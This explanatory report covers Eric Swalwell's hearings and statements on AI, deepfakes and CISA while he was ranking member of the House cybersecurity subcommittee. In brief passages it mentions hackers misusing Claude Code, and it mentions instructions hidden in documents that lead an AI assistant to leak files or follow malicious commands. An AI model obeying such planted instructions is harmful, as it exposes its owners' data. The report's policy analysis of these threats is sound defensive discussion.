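# Eric Swalwell on AI threats as ranking member of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, 2023–2025

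## What was Swalwell's post, and what could he do about AI from it?

Eric Swalwell is a former Democratic congressman from California. He was the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, on the House Homeland Security Committee's Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection from February 2023 until April 2026. Republicans held the House throughout those years, so he never chaired the subcommittee. It oversees the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that defends federal networks and helps the owners of power grids, water systems and hospitals defend theirs. As ranking member, he spoke about cyberattacks that use AI, deepfakes (AI-made video, images or audio that falsely depict real people) and CISA's own use of AI.

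### The subcommittee and CISA

*Chairman Garbarino Announces Rep. Ogles to Lead Cybersecurity Subcommittee* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025) gives the subcommittee's official remit as CISA and the cybersecurity work of the rest of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. The remit lists federal networks, critical infrastructure, and cooperation between the government and the companies and local authorities that own the infrastructure, but not AI. Members could ask what DHS and CISA were doing about AI and write bills on that, but other committees were responsible for general rules for AI developers, the military's use of AI and most election law.

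CISA, which Congress created in 2018, has the most authority over federal civilian agencies. It issues them binding operational directives, which order them to fix a given weakness by a given date. But Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reported that more than three quarters of those agencies had missed a CISA deadline for securing their cloud services. The DHS inspector general found that CISA lacks the power to make them comply.

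CISA has less power over private companies. It coordinates voluntary partnerships across 16 critical infrastructure sectors and offers owners free security services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The success of these efforts depends heavily on whether private owners are willing to pay for better security and report breaches that may embarrass them. States and towns also get some money. Gottumukkala (2026), then CISA's acting director, testified that DHS had offered $91.7 million in cybersecurity grants to states and territories and $12.1 million to tribal governments the year before.

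Congress did vote for one major mandate. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require infrastructure companies to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The requirement takes effect only when CISA issues a final rule, which was still waiting for White House review in November 2026, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). So throughout Swalwell's time in the post, the law did not yet require a utility or hospital to tell CISA about an attack. Nobody in government had a full count of such attacks, let alone of those that involved AI.

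Swalwell (2023) said in *CISA 2025*, his statement for an April 2023 hearing, that the agency's budget had nearly doubled since its founding. Starks (2026) reported in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* that by November 2026 the agency had cut almost a third of its staff and was trying to hire again.

### Who led the subcommittee, 2023–2026

Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, gave Swalwell the post on February 7, 2023 (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Announces Committee on Homeland Security Subcommittee Ranking Members*, 2023). The month before, Speaker Kevin McCarthy had forced Swalwell off the House Intelligence Committee. Swalwell had already worked on cybersecurity. Inside Cybersecurity's *Cyber personnel* credits him with helping to add an amendment to the annual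 defence bill for fiscal 2023 on cyber training for industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and pipelines.

The Republican chair was Andrew Garbarino of New York, who had been ranking member in the previous Congress, when Democrats had the majority. Industry liked him for his bipartisan lawmaking and his preference for collaboration over regulation, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Garbarino named to chair House Homeland cyber panel*. He and Swalwell led the subcommittee together for almost two and a half years, until Garbarino became chair of the full committee. He took that post in July 2025, according to The Record's *House Homeland Security chairman keeps attention on cyber issues* (2025).

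Garbarino did not name his successor, Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, until November 18, 2025, after the August recess and a record-long government shutdown. Two days later Swalwell announced that he was running for governor of California. He resigned from Congress in April 2026 after allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denies. He overlapped with Ogles for just under five months and with Garbarino for about 29, and any comparison of the two pairings has to allow for that difference.

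On April 28, 2026, the committee's Democrats chose Delia Ramirez of Illinois to replace Swalwell. She had been the full committee's vice ranking member since 2023, according to CyberScoop's *Rep. Delia Ramirez takes over as top House cybersecurity Dem*.

### What a ranking member can and cannot do

A ranking member's most reliable power is time to speak at hearings. The *Rules of the Committee on Homeland Security for the 119th Congress* (2025), printed in the Congressional Record and covering 2025 and 2026, allow the chair and the ranking member five minutes each for an opening statement. The two also question witnesses first, for five minutes each, before the other members take turns by seniority. Members then have ten business days to submit further questions for the hearing record. Much of the evidence for Swalwell's views on AI comes from these statements and questions, and the format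 shapes it, since five minutes leaves room for only a few themes and perhaps three or four questions.

He could also help choose who testified. A House rule entitles the minority to call its own witnesses on at least one day of any hearing if a majority of the minority members ask. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) explains that the majority nearly always invites the minority's witness after some negotiation, so the minority needs the rule only if the majority refuses. Even then, the majority sets the date, may add its own witnesses, and judges what testimony is relevant.

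Swalwell could offer amendments when the subcommittee or the full committee took up a bill, and he could attach dissenting views to the full committee's report on it. The House Clerk's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Subcommittee* lists five voting Republicans and four voting Democrats under Ogles, so an amendment needed at least one Republican vote to pass.

He could not set the agenda. The chair decides what business comes up, and even a subcommittee chair needs the full committee chair's approval for a hearing date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), three members may request a special meeting in writing, but if the chair ignores the request, only a majority of the committee can force the meeting. The ranking member has a small say over timing, because a chair who wants to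 hold a hearing on less than a week's notice needs either the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote.

Swalwell also could not issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The committee gives that power only to the chair of the full committee, who must notify the ranking member before using it. Garbarino did not have it either while he led only the subcommittee.

A ranking member can still write to an agency or a company and publish the letter, but the recipient may decline to answer. The law firm Covington still advises companies to treat such "voluntary requests" with care, because the minority may later win the majority and ask again with a subpoena (*Today's Press Release Could Be Tomorrow's Subpoena*, 2026). Members of the minority can also ask Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, for a study. Five Democrats on the committee did so in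 August 2026, after Swalwell had left, asking it to study the staff cuts at CISA (Geller, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*, 2026). Members can also hold an unofficial "shadow hearing" without the Republicans, as the Democrats did on the day they chose Ramirez.

For a ranking member who wanted a law on AI and cybersecurity, the practical approach was to work with a Republican. This had some chance of success. In a March 2023 statement in *CISA 2025*, Swalwell (2023) pointed to the subcommittee's history of bipartisan laws, including laws on cybersecurity grants for state and local governments and on the security of federal networks. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will control the agenda from January 2027, too late for him to benefit.

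### The programmes behind the hearings

Swalwell and the witnesses often refer to government programmes by name and assume that the listener knows them.

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI is best known for requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department, but it also gave work to DHS and CISA. Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had to assess the risks of using AI in their sectors, coordinating with CISA on risks that cut across sectors. DHS had to turn existing federal guidance on AI risk into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners, and to test AI tools for finding and fixing flaws in government systems. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under it and undo whatever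 conflicted with his own policy. CISA kept the powers Congress had given it but lost the presidential instruction behind much of its AI work.

CISA published its AI roadmap in November 2023, two weeks after Biden signed the order. The roadmap listed five tasks for the agency: to use AI responsibly in its own work, to help make AI systems secure, to protect critical infrastructure from malicious uses of AI, to cooperate with other agencies and countries, and to train its staff. It came with no new money or legal powers.

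Secure by Design is CISA's guidance, first issued in April 2023, that software makers should build security in from the start instead of leaving customers to add it. For example, they should ship products without default passwords and turn on multi-factor login for everyone. Dozens of companies signed a pledge to this effect in May 2024, but both the guidance and the pledge are voluntary. CISA says AI software should meet the same standard, and in November 2023 it joined Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in publishing guidelines for developing AI systems securely.

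A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a piece of software. Most programs contain code that other people wrote, often several layers deep. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, a company that has the list can look up which of its products are affected without having to search for them. Biden brought these lists into federal purchasing with an earlier cybersecurity order, Executive Order 14028 of May 2021. The idea has since spread to AI, where the list might also name the model and its training data. Starks reported that the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require an AI bill of materials for every AI product sold to the Defense Department.

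The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA set up in August 2021, brings the agency together with technology, telecommunications and security companies to plan for attacks and share information during them. Membership is voluntary. In 2024 the collaborative began running exercises with AI companies on incidents involving AI systems.

Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) is the programme CISA uses to monitor federal civilian networks. CISA gives agencies tools that record which devices are on a network, who has access to it and which known flaws remain unpatched. The results go to dashboards at each agency and at CISA. Because the programme produces so much data, it is an obvious place to try AI for defence.

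### Attacks with AI, defence with AI, and securing AI

"AI and cybersecurity" can refer to three different problems, and members and witnesses often slide from one to another within a single answer.

One threat is attacks made with AI. A criminal might use a language model to write convincing phishing emails in a language he does not speak, clone an executive's voice to order a bank transfer, or set an AI agent to look for a way into a network. The victim need not use AI. Most of the remedies are familiar, such as faster patching and stronger login checks, but they are more urgent because attackers can work faster and in greater numbers. Deepfakes also belong in this category, though they target people's beliefs more often than their computers.

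Defence with AI means using it to spot intruders, sort alerts or find flaws before an attacker does. For CISA, this mainly involves buying tools, having staff who can use them, and knowing when a tool is wrong.

Securing AI means protecting the AI systems themselves. Someone might steal a model, tamper with its training data, or hide instructions in a document so that an AI assistant reading it leaks its owner's files. Secure by Design and bills of materials matter most here. Much of the responsibility lies with developers, over whom CISA has little authority.

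The first three tasks in CISA's roadmap closely match these problems. Hearings have separated the problems less clearly. The subcommittee's June 12, 2025 session, listed in the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Cybersecurity & Infrastructure Protection (119th Congress)*, was titled "Security to Model: Securing Artificial Intelligence to Strengthen Cybersecurity", which combines securing AI with using it for defense. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Examine Ways to Combat Emerging Cyber Threats* (2025) describes a December 2025 meeting where two of the committee's subcommittees discussed both threats from AI and other new technologies and how to defend networks with them.

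Attacks made with AI and the problem of securing AI are discussed together because real cases involve both. The December hearing followed a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic that Chinese hackers had used its Claude Code tool to attack companies and government agencies around the world. The victims were attacked with AI, and Anthropic had failed to keep its own system from being misused. A member of Congress would have needed to ask about both to understand the case.

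## What did he say about AI-enabled attacks and deepfakes in 2023 and 2024?

Swalwell made his main statement on AI in 2023 and 2024 at a subcommittee hearing on December 12, 2023, about how DHS and CISA should help secure AI. He warned about deepfakes in his opening remarks, but he asked mostly about how companies can defend themselves and how the government can punish hackers. He left it to the witnesses to explain what attackers might do with AI.

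All four witnesses worked in industry: Ian Swanson of Protect AI, Debbie Taylor Moore of IBM Consulting, Timothy O'Neill of Hitachi Vantara and Alex Stamos of the security company SentinelOne. Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook and Yahoo, was the Democrats' witness, and Swalwell spent most of his time on him.

### The opening statement

The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official record of the hearing, contains both the speech Swalwell gave and the text he had prepared. In both, he called AI "a potent dual-use technology", meaning that it can serve attackers as well as defenders. The only harmful use he discussed in any detail was deepfakes, which he said had become cheaper, easier to make and more convincing. He said a foreign adversary could use them to impersonate public figures or ruin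 their credibility. He did not describe an AI-enabled cyberattack, such as automated phishing or malware written by a model.

Swalwell gave different examples of the harm deepfakes could do in his prepared text and in his speech. In the prepared text, Swalwell (2023), in *Considering DHS’ and CISA’s Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that a jealous ex-boyfriend now needed little skill to make a revenge porn video, and a criminal little skill to make a child abuse video. When he spoke, he left out both examples and said instead that deepfakes could "move markets, change election outcomes, and affect personal relationships". These words appear in the official record and in the transcript that Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, prepared for the news site Tech Policy Press. Swalwell did not explain the change, and he may simply have been reluctant to talk about child abuse aloud. Anyone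 who only heard the speech would have thought he was worried mainly about voters and investors, although the press release would have brought women and children to mind first.

In both versions, he proposed investing in technology that helps the public recognise deepfakes. He called watermarking a good start but insufficient. A watermark is a signal, usually hidden, that an AI company puts in its output so software can identify it. This fails if the forger uses a tool that adds no watermark or strips the watermark out, so Swalwell's caution was reasonable. But he named no other technology and proposed no penalty for making or spreading a deepfake.

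Swalwell thought most of the principles needed to secure AI itself already existed. He was pleased that CISA's roadmap had put AI into Secure by Design and the software bill of materials instead of creating new programmes. Swanson, whose company sells security for AI systems, agreed only in part. He called Secure by Design a good foundation, but told members that AI is made of data as well as code and needs different tools to protect it. He wanted a separate "machine learning bill of materials" to record how each model was built and by whom.

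Swanson had a commercial interest in this, since his company's software produces such lists. He cited a critical weakness in a model registry, the software in which a company stores its AI models. Researchers had found it through a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. An intruder could have used the weakness to alter a model, steal it or move on to other systems. Swalwell did not question Swanson in either round, so it is unclear whether the argument changed his mind.

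He also praised the guidelines for secure AI development that CISA and its British counterpart had issued two weeks earlier. The FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and other countries had signed them. He wanted allied governments and federal agencies to align their AI policies "without stifling innovation or unnecessarily slowing deployment".

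The last part of Swalwell's statement was about CISA's own use of AI. He mentioned the AI-enabled endpoint detection the agency already had, which watches individual computers for signs of an intruder, and the flaw-fixing tools that Biden's order had told DHS to test. He wanted to know what else AI could do for the agency. In the prepared text, he argued that CISA's success depends on drawing conclusions from many unconnected streams of data. He expected more data from mandatory incident reports, from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, and from CyberSentry, a programme through which CISA monitors the networks of infrastructure companies that agree to take part. AI, he suggested, might help analysts keep up. In the speech he shortened all this to a few words about "analytic capacity", then asked colleagues not to cut CISA's budget.

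Using AI to analyse incident reports was probably his most specific idea about AI that day, and it concerned a real problem at CISA. But AI can't analyse the reports until they are filed, and filing them is not yet mandatory.

### Small firms, lawyers and security staff

Swalwell began his first five minutes by worrying that children in school districts without the money would not learn to use AI while others would. He called that "a separate issue" and asked Stamos what AI could do "on the predictive side" to help small and medium-sized businesses see threats coming, and whether they could afford it yet.

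Stamos replied that a small business has never been able to protect itself alone at the level now required. He suggested moving its systems to the cloud, where a provider that runs email for 100,000 companies can spread the cost of a security team of 400 or 500 people across all of them. It could also hire a managed security service, an outside firm that watches its network. If the AI worked as he hoped, the owner would get a phone call about an attempted break-in that the service had already dealt with.

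This was good advice about outsourcing, but it left open whether AI could predict attacks. Stamos had come closer to an answer a few minutes earlier, when another member asked how security companies used AI. He said they used it mainly to sort through the billions of events that a medium-sized company's network records each day, because people cannot read them all. It was "not super inventive yet," he said, and still had trouble noticing new kinds of attack. This suggests that the AI tools a small firm could buy in late 2023 would help it detect attacks faster but do little to predict them.

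Swalwell next asked what CISA could do with the private sector. Stamos wanted it to get incident reporting running and to help companies talk to each other. He said criminals trade code and techniques on online forums, while a breached company is often in "a lawyer-imposed silo", forbidden to discuss the breach with anyone.

On the legal risks, Stamos recalled a breach in which four law firms joined every call because different parts of the company's board were suing each other. He blamed the shareholder lawsuits that follow any breach at a public company, and the new disclosure rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he thought had made lawyers too important in the response.

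The last topic was the shortage of staff. Stamos recommended community colleges and retraining to fill entry-level jobs, such as analyst posts responding to alerts, since the work does not require a computer science degree. He called chief information security officer "the worst C-level job in all of public capitalism". The SEC was pursuing the security chief of SolarWinds, the software company that Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. Two of Stamos's friends had turned down such posts in the previous month because they feared personal liability.

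After the opening question, the conversation moved away from AI. Swalwell followed Stamos's written testimony, in places almost word for word. Stamos had written that "Legal risks bend companies away from smart, transparent responses", and Swalwell asked whether he saw legal risks "bending companies away from smart, transparent responses". Swalwell then turned to the difficulty of hiring security chiefs, which was also the next point in the testimony. Members often use their time to let a friendly witness make his case, so the exchange is better evidence of Stamos's views than of Swalwell's.

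The same testimony listed ways AI could help attackers, but Swalwell did not ask about them. Criminals were already using language models to write ransom demands and other messages in better English. Stamos expected AI to speed up the search for vulnerable machines after someone discloses a new flaw, and to write working attack code by analysing a program. He also foresaw malware that could navigate a network without a human operator. He told a Republican member that his "real fear" was that such malware might get into a power company's isolated network and work out for itself how to shut down the grid.

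Stamos thought that defenders might have the advantage for the moment, because security companies had been investing in AI for a decade, but he did not expect it to last. He wrote that small groups of people might before long supervise AI agents that carried out the break-ins. A Chinese campaign that used Claude Code, which Anthropic disclosed two years later, was an early case of something like this. Stamos's testimony is a better starting point than Swalwell's statement for learning what the subcommittee heard about AI-enabled attacks in 2023.

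### Punishing hackers and banning ransoms

Swalwell opened his second round by asking Moore and O'Neill how important it was to set AI security standards with allies. Moore said much of the world already relies on the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, and copies its work. O'Neill praised CISA for its constant contact with people in the field, at home and abroad. Neither mentioned a standard on which allies disagreed or anything CISA should do differently, and Swalwell moved on.

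He then told Stamos that he wanted "to vent a little bit". As a former prosecutor, he doubted that punishment deterred any other crime as little as it deterred cybercrime. He said American investigators could build a case against a hacker in Russia and send Moscow a red notice, a request through Interpol to find and arrest a suspect, but the Russian police would ignore it. He asked whether anything could deter such people, whether AI would help, and whether Congress should re-examine the limits on private companies "going offensive". US law generally forbids a company to break into its attacker's computers, even in response to a theft.

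Stamos defended the red notices. He said Russian criminals like to travel to Cyprus, where they keep their money, and a 22-year-old who can never travel again has lost something. He opposed letting companies strike back but wanted the government to do it. He had the impression that the military's Cyber Command had disrupted ransomware gangs' operations after the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which cut fuel supplies on the East Coast, but that this effort was now "slacking off". He admitted that he could not see the classified side. He did not say whether AI would help, and Swalwell did not repeat the question.

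Swalwell also took no position on striking back. He only asked whether to reconsider the limits, and when the witness said no, he did not dispute it.

Stamos then proposed that Congress outlaw ransom payments. He thought the government's existing policy of sanctioning certain gangs had failed and had mostly created work for lawyers. In his opening remarks, which Miller transcribed, he estimated that American companies were still paying more than $2 billion a year in ransoms, and said the gangs invested the money in better attacks. He wrote that a company that had decided to pay now needed five to seven days to get the money to the criminals, mostly because of compliance checks.

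Swalwell and Stamos had discussed a ban before, and Swalwell agreed that "in a perfect world" it would stop the attacks. But he worried that just after the law took effect, gangs would test whether victims still paid, and might cripple critical infrastructure to find out. Stamos did not dispute this, and said there would be "6 months of carnage" while the gangs tried to force the United States to reverse the policy.

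He thought it worth enduring if Congress prepared properly. He wanted Congress to pass the ban with support from both parties, because criminals would find it easier to blackmail a president who had acted alone. He also thought Congress should delay the ban's start and use the time to help nonprofits and local governments, for example by buying them insurance. When Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, asked him to say more, he added that the law could have no exceptions, because if it exempted hospitals, the gangs would attack only hospitals. He also wanted grants to replace the old Windows networks that many towns and counties still run, and a campaign of indictments and cyber operations against the gangs during the worst months.

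The six-month figure was a guess, and Stamos told Lee that he was perhaps being "a little too colorful". His case also assumes that the gangs are "somewhat rational actors" who will change their business once it stops making money. That is plausible, but only if victims obey the ban. A company facing ruin has a strong reason to pay in secret, and neither he nor Swalwell discussed how the government would catch it. Swalwell had found the plan's weakest point, the first few months, and Stamos had a serious answer. Swalwell thanked him without saying whether he was persuaded, and called the hearing one of the subcommittee's most productive of the year.

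### Fake candidates and troll farms

In his opening statement Swalwell had said he hoped the witnesses would talk about deepfakes, but it was two other Democrats who asked about them. One of them, Troy Carter of Louisiana, had seen a social media video of what looked and sounded like the president, and asked how the public could know what was real. O'Neill wanted to give people an easy way to check whether a recording was authentic, which is close to what Swalwell had in mind. Stamos would have started with the law. He said it was entirely legal to use AI in political advertising, and that although the platforms had a duty to look for fakes, detecting them was technically hard.

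Robert Menendez of New Jersey then asked what risk AI posed to elections, and Stamos's reply counts against part of Swalwell's statement. Stamos thought there was "too much focus" on a fake video of a presidential candidate, because every news organisation in the world would investigate it. He was more afraid of the volume of fake content AI could produce. To interfere in the 2016 election, he said, the Russians had to fill a building in St. Petersburg with people who spoke English. Now "a couple of guys with a graphics card" could produce as many fake profiles, photos and posts as 20 or 30 people used to.

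Stamos considered Swalwell's main example, an adversary who poses as a public figure, overrated. Swalwell's remedy would also do little about a troll farm, since a tool that recognises fake video is of no use against thousands of written posts from invented people. Stamos wanted the intelligence agencies to resume telling the FBI what they know about foreign accounts, so that it could warn the social media companies. That arrangement had broken down amid lawsuits and congressional investigations, and he asked Congress to define in law what officials may say to the companies.

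But Stamos's argument holds only for famous people. Reporters will not rush to examine a fake video of a private citizen, and a fake revenge porn video harms its victim even if everyone knows it is fake. Swalwell raised these cases in his prepared text but left them out of his speech, which meant omitting the part of his warning that Stamos's objection does not answer.

Local elections are also harder to protect than Stamos suggested. In January 2024, a month after the hearing, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated Biden's voice and told them not to vote. The authorities soon identified and stopped the calls, which supports Stamos, but only after voters had received them. Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, brought up the case at a hearing that May and worried that someone could aim similar fakes at a few precincts in a close state, where the local clerk would have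 little money or expertise to respond.

### Deepfakes in 2024

Garcia was speaking at the full Homeland Security Committee's hearing on AI on May 22, 2024. Swalwell also asked questions there, about how to protect performers and writers while still embracing AI, but not about cyberattacks or elections. According to the printed record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Advancing Innovation (AI)* (2025), he began with the actress Scarlett Johansson, whose voice, he said, had been "essentially" stolen for an AI product. She had complained that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like her; OpenAI said it belonged to another actress. In his view, performers and writers did not oppose the technology but wanted rights over their voices and likenesses, and payment for their use. He noted that entertainment was California's second-largest source of jobs.

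He had put the question to Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, who said that workers' rights were a little outside his field and advised Congress to anticipate the problems of the next five or ten years. One bill on the subject, the NO FAKES Act, would give people a right to control digital replicas of their voice and image. Rep. Dean's office has announced its reintroduction with sponsors from both parties.

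In his other question, Swalwell returned to unequal schools. He compared Pleasanton, a rich town in his district, with poorer places such as Hayward and San Lorenzo, and asked what companies could do to bring AI to their classrooms. Ajay Amlani of iProov, which makes face-verification software, replied that AI was spreading to everyone, including criminals, and that it could help unskilled people write malware and demand ransoms. Swalwell thanked him and asked no further questions.

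Others at the hearing did ask about attacks. Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, asked how likely AI was to drive an attack as large as NotPetya, the malware that disrupted shipping and other industries worldwide in 2017. Michael Sikorski of the security company Palo Alto Networks called it "an absolute threat". He told another member that attackers had so far used AI mostly to trick people, with phishing for example, and were only starting to use it to scout networks and produce variants of malware.

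Outside the committee, Swalwell continued to treat deepfakes as an election problem, including for his own campaign. In April 2024 his re-election campaign announced that it would use Wolfsbane.ai, a tool that encodes video and audio in a way meant to make them hard to clone. In the announcement, which the security news site Hackread carried, he called such tools "a necessity". The company's founders had approached him after his remarks on deepfakes, according to Sumability's *Swalwell Partners with AI Startup to Combat Deepfakes in Reelection Bid* (2024), a machine-written news summary and therefore not a strong source. Even if the tool works, it protects only the recordings that the campaign has treated, so a forger could still use Swalwell's many hours of footage from television and hearings.

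He also cosponsored one bill on the subject, the Securing Elections From AI Deception Act. It was introduced in the House on June 27, 2024 and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day. FastDemocracy's *Securing Elections From AI Deception Act* (2024) lists no further action.

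## What did he ask of the federal government in 2025?

In 2025 Swalwell spoke about AI mostly as something federal agencies were buying. He wanted them to adopt it quickly but securely, and warned that they were losing the people who could do that. He made this case most fully at a subcommittee hearing on June 12. Some of its ideas had come up two weeks earlier at a full committee hearing on cyber defence and regulation at Stanford University.

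### The Stanford hearing

The only members who took part in the May 28 hearing were Garbarino, Swalwell and Mark Green of Tennessee, then the committee's chair. Swalwell, who also had a meeting elsewhere in the building, was not there when it began. According to the transcript, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Innovation Nation* (2025), he spoke briefly and submitted his prepared statement without reading it.

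*Field Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Eric Swalwell* (2025) was more specific about attackers than his 2023 speech. In it he wrote, but did not say aloud, that AI had made phishing more sophisticated and that deepfakes had helped North Korean hackers get into company networks by posing as applicants for remote jobs. In 2023 he had worried about fakes of public figures. Fake job applicants, who trick employers into giving them logins, are much closer to CISA's usual work.

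He first asked what federal support for university research had done for cybersecurity. In his prepared statement he had criticised the Trump administration for cutting research money and student visas. The Stanford Daily's *US House Committee on Homeland Security urges cybersecurity action at Stanford hearing* (2025) noted that the administration had just moved to revoke Chinese students' visas and to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, largely agreed with Swalwell. He called university research one of the country's greatest competitive advantages and regretted that the government had lost "a lot of critical expertise". He also thought universities needed reform and perhaps had too much overhead.

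Swalwell then asked, as the father of three young children, when children should start learning about AI. Jeanette Manfra of Google Cloud recommended teaching them early about both the risks and the benefits. Jack Cable, a former CISA official, was more worried about software developers, and said that none of the top 20 American computer science programmes required a security course.

Swalwell next asked about quantum computers, which may one day break the encryption that protects most data. Manfra thought the government's 2035 target for moving to stronger encryption was still good, but warned that the work takes years. Wendi Whitmore of the security company Palo Alto Networks thought 2035 was far too late.

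He ended by asking for clearer criteria for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and a two-way flow of information, since companies complain that they give the government more than they get back. Whitmore agreed, and added that shared information is useful only if it arrives in time and someone can act on it. Manfra asked what the sharing was for. "Just generally reducing cyber risk is too broad," she said, and she wanted the collaborative to pick particular threats and sectors. Her proposal was more practical than Swalwell's, because information can flow both ways and still not be what either side needs.

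Swalwell asked nothing about securing AI, but Garbarino raised the subject. Cable told the committee that even the best AI models write vulnerable code 30% to 40% of the time. Cable's new company, Corridor, sells a tool to prevent this, so he had a commercial interest in the problem. He had also helped lead Secure by Design at CISA, where people often asked him whether it would stifle innovation. He said it did the opposite, because the design choices that make software secure also make it better and cheaper to maintain.

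### Security without delay

Swalwell (2025) opened his June 12 statement, *Hearing Statement of Cybersecurity & Infrastructure Protection Subcommittee Ranking Member Eric Swalwell*, by disputing the belief that security and innovation are "a zero-sum game" in which more of one means less of the other. He said people had for years blamed insecure technology on the race to market.

Swalwell answered that much of the delay comes from adding security at the end of development. Suppose a company finds, a week before launch, that its AI assistant can open every employee's files. It must then redesign the product or ship it with the flaw. If it had limited the assistant's access from the start, it would have had less to fix. Swalwell concluded that developers who follow Secure by Design can bring products to market quickly and securely.

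He then applied this reasoning to the government. The United States was competing for dominance in AI, and Trump, like Biden, was urging agencies to deploy it faster. Swalwell supported both aims but said that "none of this requires us to sideline security". If early security work saves time later, the race is no reason to drop safeguards.

The argument works well for mistakes that are easy to avoid early and hard to repair later, but it is weaker as a general rule. At Stanford, McMaster had predicted that whatever security procedures the government imposed would be in tension with adopting AI models quickly. He thought China could adopt models faster, and he wanted incentives for security that would not slow Americans down. Some checks take time however early they begin, so an agency that tests a model before using it will start later than one that skips the test.

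At Stanford, Green, who had run a health care company, gave a plausible reason why companies ship insecure products if secure ones are just as quick to make. The first company to market gains a financial advantage, while its customers bear much of the cost of any flaws. He and Cable were both willing to consider making software companies legally liable for preventable flaws. In his June statement, Swalwell proposed no liability or mandate and relied on guidance, which companies can ignore.

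Kiran Chinnagangannagari of the security company Securin, one of the June witnesses, said developers had not adopted secure-by-design standards that were two decades old. He said AI was making the problem worse because people with no software experience could now produce code. He asked Congress for a mandate, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Microsoft, Securin, and More Cyber Leaders Testify on Using AI* (2025).

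### What he meant by governance

Swalwell said in June that "AI without governance is a recipe for disaster." He wanted CISA and the standards institute NIST to tell agencies and developers how to build and deploy AI securely, a more modest request than a new regulator. He also hoped the witnesses would explain what buyers should ask AI vendors, who is responsible for each part of security, and how to check that a running system still works as intended.

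Replying to Garbarino, two witnesses addressed what buyers should ask. Chinnagangannagari said that companies using AI models did not know what data had gone into them, and proposed a label like the ingredient list on food. Steve Faehl of Microsoft said many agencies wanted to test AI products but hesitated to hand over their own data. He said a common set of test data from the government would let them compare products without doing so. The summary, published by the committee's Republican majority, includes none of Swalwell's questions.

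For monitoring, Swalwell wanted to build on Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, the CISA programme that shows agencies which devices and unpatched flaws are on their networks. This was sensible, because agencies already have the tools and dashboards. But the programme would need new capabilities, because a fully patched server can still run a model that follows malicious instructions hidden in a document. To catch that, an agency would need to know which models it runs, what data they can reach and when their behaviour changes.

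The task is harder with AI agents, which act with less supervision than chatbots. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that members and witnesses at the hearing had mixed views of agents. The programme also had older problems with its guidance, which the Government Accountability Office had just criticised, according to Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2025).

Swalwell did not mention deepfakes in his June opening statement or describe any way attackers use AI, although he had written about both for Stanford. This is partly because the hearing was about securing AI and using it for defence, though Garbarino's opening statement did cover attackers.

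### Why he praised Trump's AI memos

Swalwell complained that some members of the administration had suggested security was a barrier to innovation. But he was pleased with the administration's written policy and singled out "the early April OMB memos", two memos on AI that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had issued on April 3, 2025.

The first memo covers how agencies use AI. It tells them to remove obstacles to adoption, but also sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" systems, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their likely effects, monitor them once in use and maintain human oversight. The second memo covers purchasing. It tells agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor and to write contracts that stop vendors from training their models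 on non-public government data without permission.

The memos replaced two that Biden's budget office had issued in 2024 and kept much of their structure, so Swalwell could praise them without changing his position and also hold the administration to its own rules. He said they maintained Biden's commitment to security, which was a fair description of the text. But the memos bind agencies and affect companies only through contracts. They also exempt national security systems and allow an agency's chief AI officer to waive the safeguards for a particular use.

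They also require a lot of skilled work, because someone at each agency has to run the tests, read the contracts and notice when a system starts to fail.

### The loss of staff

Swalwell ended his June statement by warning of "brain drain". He said there had been "an exodus of talent" from CISA, NIST, every federal office that handles purchasing or information technology, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for university research. He argued that the government could not make full use of AI without people who know how to buy and secure it.

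On April 10, 2025, Swalwell wrote to CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, to demand a briefing before any large cuts, according to CyberExperts' *Congressman Swalwell Challenges Controversial Personnel Reductions at CISA Headquarters*. He cited reports that the agency might cut nearly 40% of its headquarters staff. In an opinion article for CyberScoop, he blamed the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk led, and demanded that it leave CISA. He predicted that the cuts would invite an attack and that "Trump will be responsible".

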